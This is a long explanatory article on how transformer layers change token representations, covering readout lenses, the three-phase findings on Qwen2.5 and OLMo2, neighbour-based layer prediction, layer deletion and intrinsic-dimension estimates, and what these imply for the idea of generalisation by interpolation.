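# How transformer layers change token representations, and whether this explains generalisation by interpolation

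## How does a transformer turn a token into a prediction?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. A transformer represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and changes these vectors in a series of steps called layers. It then turns the output of the last layer into a prediction. Researchers often describe the changes as movement through a space with many dimensions. Some hope that this movement will explain generalisation, a model's success on text that was not in its training data. One proposed explanation is interpolation, which in its simplest sense means that a model answers a new question by blending the answers to similar questions in its training data.

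### The forward pass

A token is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens match words fairly well, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve words of a German title by Einstein. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a 44% probability of being the next token, "the" 33% and "your" 15%. To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Each run, from tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, each position in the text uses information only from itself and the positions before it, so adding a token doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions.

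A transformer first looks up each input token in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its starting vector, or embedding. The vector's length, d, was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and can reach the tens of thousands in large models. Some models add a second vector that marks the token's position, while many current ones encode position later, inside attention.

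The vector then passes through the model's layers. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and the largest has 96. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a small neural network, also called a feedforward network). Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a token's position after a given layer is the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer.

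Attention brings in information from other positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position, then divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and another matrix brings the sum back to length d.

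Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, illustrate why attention is useful with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired", or "too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first version and the road in the second. A decoder-only model has not reached the last word when it processes "it", so the representation there may contain information about both. Attention computes an average weighted by similarity, taken over tokens in the current prompt and not over training examples.

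The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (2,048 in the original transformer), then applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to length d. The numbers in the longer list are called neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the block as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output weights are the vector it adds when the pattern is present.

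In most current models, both blocks work from a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Before the learned scale and shift, every normalised vector has about the same length, so a block responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. Normalisation doesn't change the stream itself, so as the stream gets longer, an addition of a fixed size changes its direction less.

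The whole layer comes down to one line:

h_l = h_(l-1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_(l-1) is the representation before layer l, and h_l is the representation after it. The attention block runs first, and its output is added to the stream before the MLP block takes the stream as input. The layer update is the sum of the two blocks' outputs. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) uses this equation for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families.

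This description does not fit every new model exactly. Several recent large models use a form of hyper-connections, which give each token a few parallel streams instead of one, as *GHC* (2026) describes. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) also covers attention residuals, where learned weights set how much of each earlier block's output goes into a later block.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised vector with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the last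 ones.

### A worked example in two dimensions

As an example, suppose a model has d = 2, one layer and a vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding vectors A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (-1, 0). It has no normalisation, because in two dimensions centring and scaling would turn almost every vector into (1, -1) or (-1, 1). The current token's vector starts at (1, 0). Attention adds (0, 1) and the MLP block adds (-0.5, 1).

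| Stage | Vector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| After attention | (1, 1) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| After the MLP block | (0.5, 2) | 17% | 77% | 6% |

The final logits are 0.5 for A, 2 for B and -0.5 for C. Raising e to these powers gives 1.65, 7.39 and 0.61, and B's share of the total is 77%.

B's final logit of 2 is the sum of 0 from the starting vector, 1 from attention and 1 from the MLP block. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same division for full-sized models, with one term for each attention head and each MLP block. Removing attention can lower B's logit by more than 1, because the MLP block's output depends on attention's output. Suppose the MLP block has one neuron, with the value ReLU(x + y - 1) and the output vector (-0.5, 1). With attention, the block's input is (1, 1), so the neuron's value is 1 and the block adds (-0.5, 1), as above.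 Without attention, the input is (1, 0), so the neuron's value is 0 and the block adds nothing. B's logit then falls to 0, and A stays at 67%.

Each layer adds its output to the vector, but that output is not a linear function of the vector. If the MLP block were linear, doubling its input would double its output. Instead, doubling the input from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises the neuron's value from 1 to 3, which triples the block's output.

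There is some disagreement about how much this additive structure explains. Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", because every block reads from it and writes to it by matrix multiplication. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that this is of very little use to researchers. If someone adds a vector to the stream at an early layer, the resulting change at a late layer is not a simple function of that vector, because the non-linear steps in between produce different outputs. The note also points out that any layered network, even one without a residual stream, can be written as a weighted sum of its blocks' outputs, with a weight of zero for all but the last. The toy model supports the objection. Elhage and colleagues had mostly studied models with one or two layers and no MLP blocks, and had set normalisation aside, so a linear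 description left out less than it would for a full transformer.

### Measures of distance and change

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. In the example, it is 2.06 between the start (1, 0) and the end (0.5, 2). Cosine similarity compares only directions, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite ones. In the example, it is 0.24. The two measures can give very different results. For instance, the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart but have a cosine similarity of 1, and normalisation would make them practically the same.

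A point's nearest neighbours are the stored points closest to it by whichever measure the researcher has chosen. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026), for instance, fits a simple map to a representation's nearest neighbours to imitate the next layer in that region. Nearest neighbours can come from any text, so they are training examples only if somebody recorded them from the training data.

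Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's for each outcome, then average these values, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions match. In the example, the KL divergence from the final distribution to the initial one is 0.62, in natural-log units.

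The usual tool for analysing the blocks themselves is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. At (1, 1), the toy MLP block's Jacobian has the rows (-0.5, -0.5) and (1, 1). At (0, 0), where the neuron is off, every entry is zero. A linear function would have the same Jacobian everywhere, so the block is not linear.

The singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular input directions, which it stretches by different amounts, paired with the output directions it turns them into. At (1, 1), the toy Jacobian turns the direction (1, 1) into the direction (-0.5, 1), stretching it by a factor of 1.58, and maps the direction (1, -1) to zero. Effective rank is a graded count of how many directions a matrix uses. It is 1 for this Jacobian and would be 2 if both directions were stretched equally. A common formula scales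 the stretch factors to sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy. Researchers also stack many representations into a matrix and compute its effective rank to see how widely the representations spread.

### Three things called a trajectory

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) traces the final token of prompts such as "What is the capital of France? The capital is" from one layer to the next, while the text and the model's weights stay fixed. The word "trajectory" on its own is best kept for this movement across layers.

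Movement across token positions is different from movement across layers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a bell curve and studied how its representations of the curve's parameters changed as the prompt supplied more numbers. The weights are fixed here too, but each new representation belongs to a later token with more text before it.

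Training, by contrast, changes the weights, and so changes the whole path that a given prompt takes. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) use "training trajectory" to mean the path of the weights. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) also uses "trajectory" for change during training. A single study can involve more than one kind of movement. Aubry and colleagues also measured movement across layers at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments in its training. A finding that paths grow straighter during training therefore comes from comparing checkpoints, and it does not mean that a token's path straightens as it passes through the layers.

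### Training examples and the interpolation hypothesis

In next-token prediction, a training example is a stretch of text and the token that came next, so a document of a thousand tokens supplies 999 examples. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a game of Claude Shannon's in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and learns the right answer after each mistake. Training also adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more probable. The penalty, or loss, for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If B is the right token in the two-dimensional example, the layer reduces the loss from 1.41 to 0.27.

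Training lowers a model's average loss on the training examples, but the aim is a low average loss on all text of the relevant kind. Nobody can compute that second average, because nobody has all the text. Guo and colleagues formally define the first average as empirical risk and the second as expected risk. A model generalises to the extent that it also does well on examples outside its training data. Researchers estimate this with held-out cases, whose answers they keep out of training.

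It can be hard to say what counts as new for a large model. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that a model trained on a question about who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, followed by its answer, could learn that answers tend to follow questions, which would help it say who wrote *The Origin of Species*. But they also note that the training data is full of books and web pages about Darwin.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) defines interpolation as predicting new cases from their similarity to training examples. Other authors use the word in other ways, such as to mean fitting the training data exactly. Gray counts Bender and colleagues among the sceptics. They call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that recombine patterns from their data.

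A predictor can work explicitly by similarity. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) describes a system that stores representations of text contexts, each with the token that followed it. For a new context, the system finds the nearest stored representations, gives the closer ones more weight, and mixes the tokens that followed them into the language model's own prediction.

Such a predictor could work as follows at the toy model's end point, (0.5, 2). Suppose the store holds (0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 3), both followed by B, and (1.5, 2), followed by A. If each neighbour's weight is e to the power of minus its squared distance from the end point, the neighbours alone give B a probability of 76%. The unembedding matrix gave 77% without using any neighbours. Since different procedures can produce such similar predictions, the similarity doesn't show which procedure a model uses.

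An ordinary transformer has no such store, only its weights. The hypothesis is that it still works in much the same way, by using its layers to move the representation of a new input close to those of familiar inputs and then interpolating its answer from the answers for those inputs.

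## What does each layer change in a token's representation?

If a model's layers move a new input's representation towards those of familiar inputs, researchers should be able to see this layer by layer. Their most common method is to convert a representation from the middle of the model into a next-token prediction, using a map called a readout lens.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

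The oldest of these maps, the logit lens, skips all the remaining layers. It normalises the middle-layer representation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as the model itself does only after its last layer. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied this to a 48-layer GPT-2 model. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave plausible words, and the predictions then slowly approached the final output. For text beginning "We train GPT-3, an aut", some middle layers predicted "oreceptor" before later ones settled on "oregressive".

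nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this works at all. Each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to keep the meaning of a direction the same from layer to layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. But a model could also rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information and could still produce the same output, while the logit lens returned nonsense.

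For example, suppose a two-dimensional model has no normalisation and only two tokens, "yes" with the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "no" with (0, 1). A middle layer represents an upcoming "no" as (2, 0), and later layers swap the two coordinates. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "yes" a probability of 88%, but the model's final output gives 88% to "no". This happens because the middle layer represents "no" in the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to "yes". A lens that swapped the coordinates before unembedding would give 88% to "no", matching the final output.

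Real models have a similar problem. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the current token instead of a possible next one. It also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between its average distribution over many texts and the model's was 4 to 5 bits. The same measure is only 0.0068 bits between the finished models Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

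The reason becomes clearer if the final logits are written in terms of a middle-layer representation h:

logits = W_U LN(h + later updates)

Here LN is normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero. If they are not zero on average, it is better to replace them with a constant vector, b. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions in which representations vary drift from layer to layer, and that a few entries with very large variance appear at some layers and not at others. They therefore multiply h by a learned matrix as well. In the notation of Lombardo and colleagues, the result is

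z = W_U LN((I + A)h + b)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If A and b are zero, this is the logit lens again. In the yes-or-no example, A has the rows (-1, 1) and (1, -1), so I + A swaps the coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues call this the tuned lens. They trained a separate A and b for each layer, keeping the model's weights fixed, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the actual next token, it isn't rewarded for learning facts that the model lacks. To check that the lens used the same information as the model, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's representations. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

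A learned lens can still make a prediction seem to arise too early, because it is trained only to match the final output and may do some of the later layers' work to get there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a similar objection, that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead uses the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one, averaged over many prompts and positions, to estimate how the current representation affects later outputs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it works best in intermediate layers, about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may not suit small models, since in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2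 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo and colleagues used 226 million tokens of text to train a tuned lens for every layer of their eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then studied each lens's matrix A to see where in the representation the lens made its corrections.

The singular vectors of A show which input directions it affects most. The top k of these directions span what the researchers call the predictive readout subspace. In the yes-or-no example, A doubles the length of vectors along (1, -1) and maps (1, 1) to zero, so for k = 1 the subspace is the line through (1, -1). The researchers tried k from 1% to 50% of the representation's dimensions and relied mainly on 5%, 10% and 15%.

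The similarity between the subspaces of two adjacent layers is the average cosine of k angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The similarity is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. As depth increases, it rises, stays nearly level for a long stretch and then falls. The two bends in this curve mark the boundaries between three phases.

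| Phase | Average share of depth | Logit lens agrees with final prediction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% | About 1% of positions | Rises |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% | 3–10% | Stays roughly level |
| Focal Convergence | 21.2% | 30–50% | Becomes more concentrated |

The learned lens agrees with the final prediction much earlier. After the first layer, its top token already matches the model's final prediction at 20% to 33% of positions (the paper reports both figures). This rises to about 35% by the end of the opening phase and 56% in the middle phase. Some of the early matches probably need little context, since a linear map can learn that "States" often follows "United" from the current token alone.

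The researchers named the phases after what they think happens in each. In the opening phase, the layers add several candidates for the next token in overlapping directions. In the middle phase, the layers raise one candidate above the others, and in the closing phase they move it into the direction that the unembedding matrix uses. The researchers did not test this account by changing representations, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

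The boundaries should also be treated with caution. The method finds one bend in each half of the curve, so it would produce three phases from almost any curve that rises and then falls. Better evidence for the boundaries is that they hardly move when k changes. The size of A also doesn't measure how much predictive information a layer contains. If the logit lens worked perfectly at some layer, A would be zero there, even though the whole prediction was present. Part of the fall in similarity near the end may therefore occur because A has less to correct.

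Throughout the models, each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the representation before it. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so this is not very surprising. In 1,536 dimensions, the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B's representations, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.02. A perpendicular update mostly turns the representation. One that is a fifth as long as the representation turns it by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by only 2%. In the closing phase, the updates are least perpendicular and grow up to ten times longer in all eight models, and they are concentrated in fewer directions in seven of them.

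Lombardo and colleagues measured the absolute cosine, which doesn't show whether an update points along the existing vector or against it. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the signed cosine in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates pointed against the vector for much of the first half of the layers, which they interpret as erasing information. Around the middle, the updates began to point along the vector, which they interpret as strengthening what was already there. At about the same depth, the updates also became much smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers.

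Larger models have more layers, and most of the extra ones lengthen the middle phase. In Qwen2.5, each additional layer adds about 0.89 layers to the middle phase, 0.11 to the opening phase and none to the closing phase. In OLMo2, it adds about 0.62 to the middle, 0.26 to the opening and 0.11 to the closing phase. These figures come from a handful of models in each family, but they suggest that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose between candidates.

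Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. Their conclusion doesn't exactly fit the three-phase result, because stretching a model evenly would lengthen all three phases in proportion. But the match between relative depths is only a broad pattern, and neither study found a new kind of computation in the deeper models.

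All these lenses show only information that bears on the next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that needed a one-token answer, the part of the representation most closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. Disturbing the highest-variance directions in this part changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later. The remaining directions had little direct connection to the next token, but the models still needed them at every step. Two representations can therefore give the same prediction through a lens but lead to different text later.

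### Predicting a layer's effect from a token's neighbours

In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Jun-Sik Yoo tests how well the movement of a token's nearest neighbours through a layer predicts the token's own movement. This test comes closer to the idea of interpolation.

Yoo took eight token positions from each of 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts and recorded their representations before and after each layer. For a given token, the method finds the 64 stored representations with the highest cosine similarity to it. It then fits a linear map, T, that takes the neighbours' positions before the layer as close as possible to their positions after it. Applying T to the token's own representation gives a prediction, and the rest is a leftover, r:

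h_l = T(h_(l-1)) + r

Each neighbourhood has its own map, so the maps together can approximate a curved function. But the leftover may contain the effects of attention, since T takes only one token at a time as input, or it may just contain non-linear changes that T is too simple to match.

The relative error is the length of the leftover divided by the length of the true next representation. It averaged 0.41 overall, with 0.18 in the best-fitting group of cases, 0.43 in the middle group and 0.62 in the worst. Yoo then replaced the layer's output with T's prediction and ran the rest of the model. The average KL divergence from the model's original output was small, rising from 0.0006 in the best group to 0.0075 in the worst.

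Cases with larger errors also tended to have larger changes in output. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. (A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the cases by either quantity gives the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.) The average correlation was 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba-family models, which have no attention, so attention can't be the only source of the pattern.

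This is in effect an interpolation test for a single layer. If the layer treats similar representations in similar ways, the neighbours' movements should be enough to predict the token's. Yoo finds that they predict most of the token's movement, and that the part they miss is related to changes in the output. However, the neighbours come from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than from a record of each model's training examples. T also predicts a vector, not an answer. Even a perfect result would show only that the layer's effect varies smoothly between nearby points, and many functions vary smoothly without storing any examples.

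The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because larger disturbances usually do more damage whatever their direction, and Yoo doesn't compare the leftovers with random errors of the same size. Within the group with the worst fits, the correlation for linear maps was only 0.06. Replacing the linear maps with small neural networks left the average error almost the same, at 0.43, but roughly halved the change in output. So we can't tell from the distance between the predicted and true vectors how much of the important information the prediction missed.

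The paper also doesn't say whether a token can be one of its own 64 neighbours. Representations in Pythia-410M have 1,024 entries, so a linear map can fit 64 separate neighbours exactly with a rank of at most 64, the limit Yoo used for the correlations. If the token were one of those neighbours, its error would be zero. The errors of 0.18 to 0.62 and the separation of training and test texts suggest that it was left out.

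But Yoo also reports that the predicted update points in almost exactly the same direction as the true one, while the leftover is often more than 60 degrees away from it. If the cosine between the two updates is 0.99, a leftover at that angle is at most about a sixth as long as the true update. A relative error of 0.41 would then require the update to be at least about 2.5 times as long as the representation it produces. The alignment and the relative error may come from different fits, and if a token was included in its own fit, near-perfect alignment would be automatic.

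A layer's output is also easier to predict when the layer changes little, but Yoo gives no result for the simplest prediction, that the layer does nothing. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has 24 layers, like Pythia-410M, and each adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ignoring the starting vector, the representation after layer l has length √l, so copying the previous representation gives a relative error of 1/√l. This is 0.20 at layer 24 and averages 0.32 over layers 2 to 24, which is lower than Yoo's average of 0.41. Real updates are not this regular, but an average error of 0.41 doesn't by itself show that using the neighbours improved the prediction.

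In the same idealised model, the representations after layers 23 and 24 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though layer 24's update is in a completely new direction. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) makes a similar point about real models. Its measure of effective depth is 1 if all the layers have essentially the same pattern of representations, and equals the number of layers, L, if the patterns are unrelated. Perpendicular updates of equal size give 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. Fifteen of the 16 models tested scored below that value, largely because their layers' updates resembled one another.

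Gahtan and colleagues also tested models with random weights and found that effective depth divided by L never differed by more than 0.018 between trained and random models. They cite Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found that the similarity between adjacent layers was above 0.99 but dropped substantially when they removed the part carried over from the previous layer. Most of this similarity therefore comes from each layer adding to a running vector.

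Predicting a layer's output may not require nearby examples. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, used a single linear map for all tokens to predict later representations in Gemma 2 2B from earlier ones. They replaced the representations at 5 of 256 positions with the map's predictions and measured the damage with perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss. Predicting fewer than five layers ahead did less than 1.2% of the damage caused by setting those representations to zero, and predicting ten layers ahead did 7.1%. Yoo used different models and measures, so the results are not directly comparable. Testing both kinds of map on the same model would show how much nearby examples improve the predictions.

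### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can also test how much a model depends on a layer by removing it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the originals' top predictions. The exception was the first layer, where deleting or swapping ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some operations can happen in either order.

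Lad and colleagues suggest that the models resemble a group of shallower networks whose outputs add together, so that losing one rarely changes the result. They also propose four stages, in which the model first combines tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally removes features that are no longer useful. Using the logit lens, they found little progress towards the final prediction in the second stage. Lombardo and colleagues used a learned lens and found steady progress throughout the models they tested. Part of the apparent jump in progress around the middle of the model may therefore be a change in how the model represents a prediction it has already begun to form.

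Csordás and colleagues later tested the effect of skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school-level maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected the current prediction but had little effect on the updates made by the layers after it. Skipping a late layer only for earlier tokens hardly changed the predictions for later tokens. They conclude that the late layers mainly refine the current prediction, while the early ones produce results that other layers and tokens use. They also found no sign that the models they tested used later layers more for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps.

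This doesn't mean that layers work independently. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much of a layer's output exists only because earlier layers were present. For two layers i and j, with j later, they define this joint part as

g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)

where g_i and g_j are the functions that compute the two layers' updates. It is the difference between what layer j adds after layer i has run and what it would add if layer i were missing. By the same reasoning, the whole output of the MLP block in the earlier toy model was a joint effect with attention. For longer runs of layers, Kim and Lim also subtract everything that smaller groups of those layers can explain.

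They tracked this quantity during the training of seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. In Pythia-410M, the joint part for two adjacent layers grew from 0.35 to 0.62 times the size of the later layer's update. For six layers, it grew from 0.02 to 0.98. These ratios can exceed 1 because the joint part and the rest of the update can partly cancel out, so they are not shares of the update.

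In all 35 combinations of model and group size, removing the joint part did more damage than removing a random vector of the same length. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The difference was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the figures for groups of four layers were 1.1 and 1.04. A random vector is also a fairly weak baseline, because most of it lies in directions that have little direct effect on the next token.

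The effect of deleting a block of layers depends on its position. Kim and Lim found that removing layers 27 and 28 from Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity from 19.3 to 32.4, while removing layers 3 to 6 raised it to 8,146. A model can therefore tolerate the loss of some late layers while depending heavily on the combined effect of early ones. In Yoo's test, the local map receives the correct input at the layer under study, and the original layers do the remaining computation. The test doesn't show whether predictions from neighbours would still work if they replaced several layers in a row, with each map receiving the errors of the one before.

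## How does the arrangement of all the representations change with depth?

Yoo's test predicted a token's next step from its neighbours at a single layer. For interpolation through a whole model, it also matters whether a token keeps the same neighbours from layer to layer. Researchers study this by collecting the representations of many tokens or prompts at every layer, then measuring how many directions the set spreads out in and which points are close together.

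### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. A coiled wire takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, representations with 4,096 entries might lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions.

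TwoNN, a common estimator, needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region, where the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second-nearest. The chance that it is less than half as far away as the second-nearest is therefore (1/2)^d, which is 50% in one dimension, 25% in two and about one in a million in twenty. So in high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost always at nearly the same distance from it.

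Let μ_i be the distance from point i to its second-nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to its nearest. The average of ln μ_i is then 1/d, and for N points the estimate is

d = N / (ln μ_1 + ln μ_2 + ... + ln μ_N)

For example, the ratios 1.10, 1.25 and 1.60 have logarithms of 0.095, 0.223 and 0.470. These add up to 0.788, so the estimate is 3/0.788, or about 3.8. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses N - 1 instead of N in the numerator, which corrects an upward bias in small samples. This lowers the estimate to 2.5 with three points, but by only 0.1% with the paper's 1,024 tokens per prompt.

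The formula assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. In a small sample, the neighbours are far apart, and the density may change or the surface may curve between them. Very short distances can also mislead, because noise can make the data look higher-dimensional, as fuzz makes a wire look three-dimensional from close up. The estimator Gride therefore compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 16th and 32nd. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) uses that pair because the estimate hardly changed with distance in that range.

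All these estimators also do badly when the true dimension is high. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested two of them on sets of known dimension. Both gave values that were too low, and the error grew drastically with the true dimension. So an estimate of 20 for a language model doesn't mean that 20 numbers would be enough to describe its representations.

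Two layers can have the same intrinsic dimension but place different points close together. To compare which points are close, researchers use neighbour overlap, the share of each point's k nearest neighbours at one layer that are also among its k nearest at the other, averaged over all points. If a token's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C at one layer and B, C and D at the next, its overlap is two-thirds.

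### Expansion and contraction

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues used both measures in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). They described an estimated dimension that rises in the early layers and then falls, a pattern that many later studies have looked for. Similar curves were already known from older convolutional image networks.

Their main results come from models of proteins and images, not of language. The ESM-2 models fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and the Image GPT models predict an image pixel by pixel. For each protein or image, the researchers averaged the representations at all positions into a single point.

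| | Protein models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension at the early peak | 20–32 | 25–32 |
| Dimension at the low after it | 5–7 | 22 |
| Neighbours kept from one layer to the next, early | About 50% | About 70% |
| Neighbours kept from one layer to the next, middle | Over 90% in the larger models | About 90% |

The researchers also counted how many of each point's neighbours had the same label. For proteins, they looked for distant relatives, which share an ancestor and a structure but have different sequences. These made up about 80% of a protein's neighbours in the low-dimensional middle layers but only 40% in the last hidden layer. In the largest image model, the share of neighbours from the same class peaked at 35%, about two-fifths of the way through the network. With 300 classes of equal size, chance would give 0.3%. In both cases, the labels matched best just after the dimension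 had fallen from its early peak. The late layers have to recover details such as an exact amino acid or pixel, which may be why the labels match less well there.

Before training, the image model's representations had about the same dimension at every layer. During training, the peak in the early layers appeared first, and the low in the layers after it appeared later. These models therefore learn the expansion, which is not simply a result of passing data through many layers.

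Valeriani and colleagues had only preliminary results for language. The intrinsic dimension of Llama 2 70B's representations had three peaks and two lows, and the representations matched the sentiment of sentences best at the first low. Later studies have confirmed a peak in the middle of many language models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found this peak in every model tested, using the last token of 50,000 100-word passages from Wikipedia. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had another peak near the end. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the highest estimates for all six models were between about 19 and 22, even though the models' representations had from 768 to 2,048 entries. This close agreement might reflect something the models share or the limits of the estimator.

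Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They prove that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, because nearly every part of a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning it can't increase the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such a function can flatten a sheet into a line, but it can't make a line fill a sheet. Yet when they applied Gride to 10,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, its estimates rose, especially in the early layers. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

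For example, suppose 100 points are scattered over a strip that is 1 unit long and 0.001 wide. The gaps between points along the strip are much larger than its width, so the estimated dimension is close to 1. If a layer makes the strip 1,000 times wider, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension was 2 throughout, but the layer has made the strip's width as important as its length. So a rising estimate can reflect a real change in the arrangement, but it shouldn't be read as a count of new variables.

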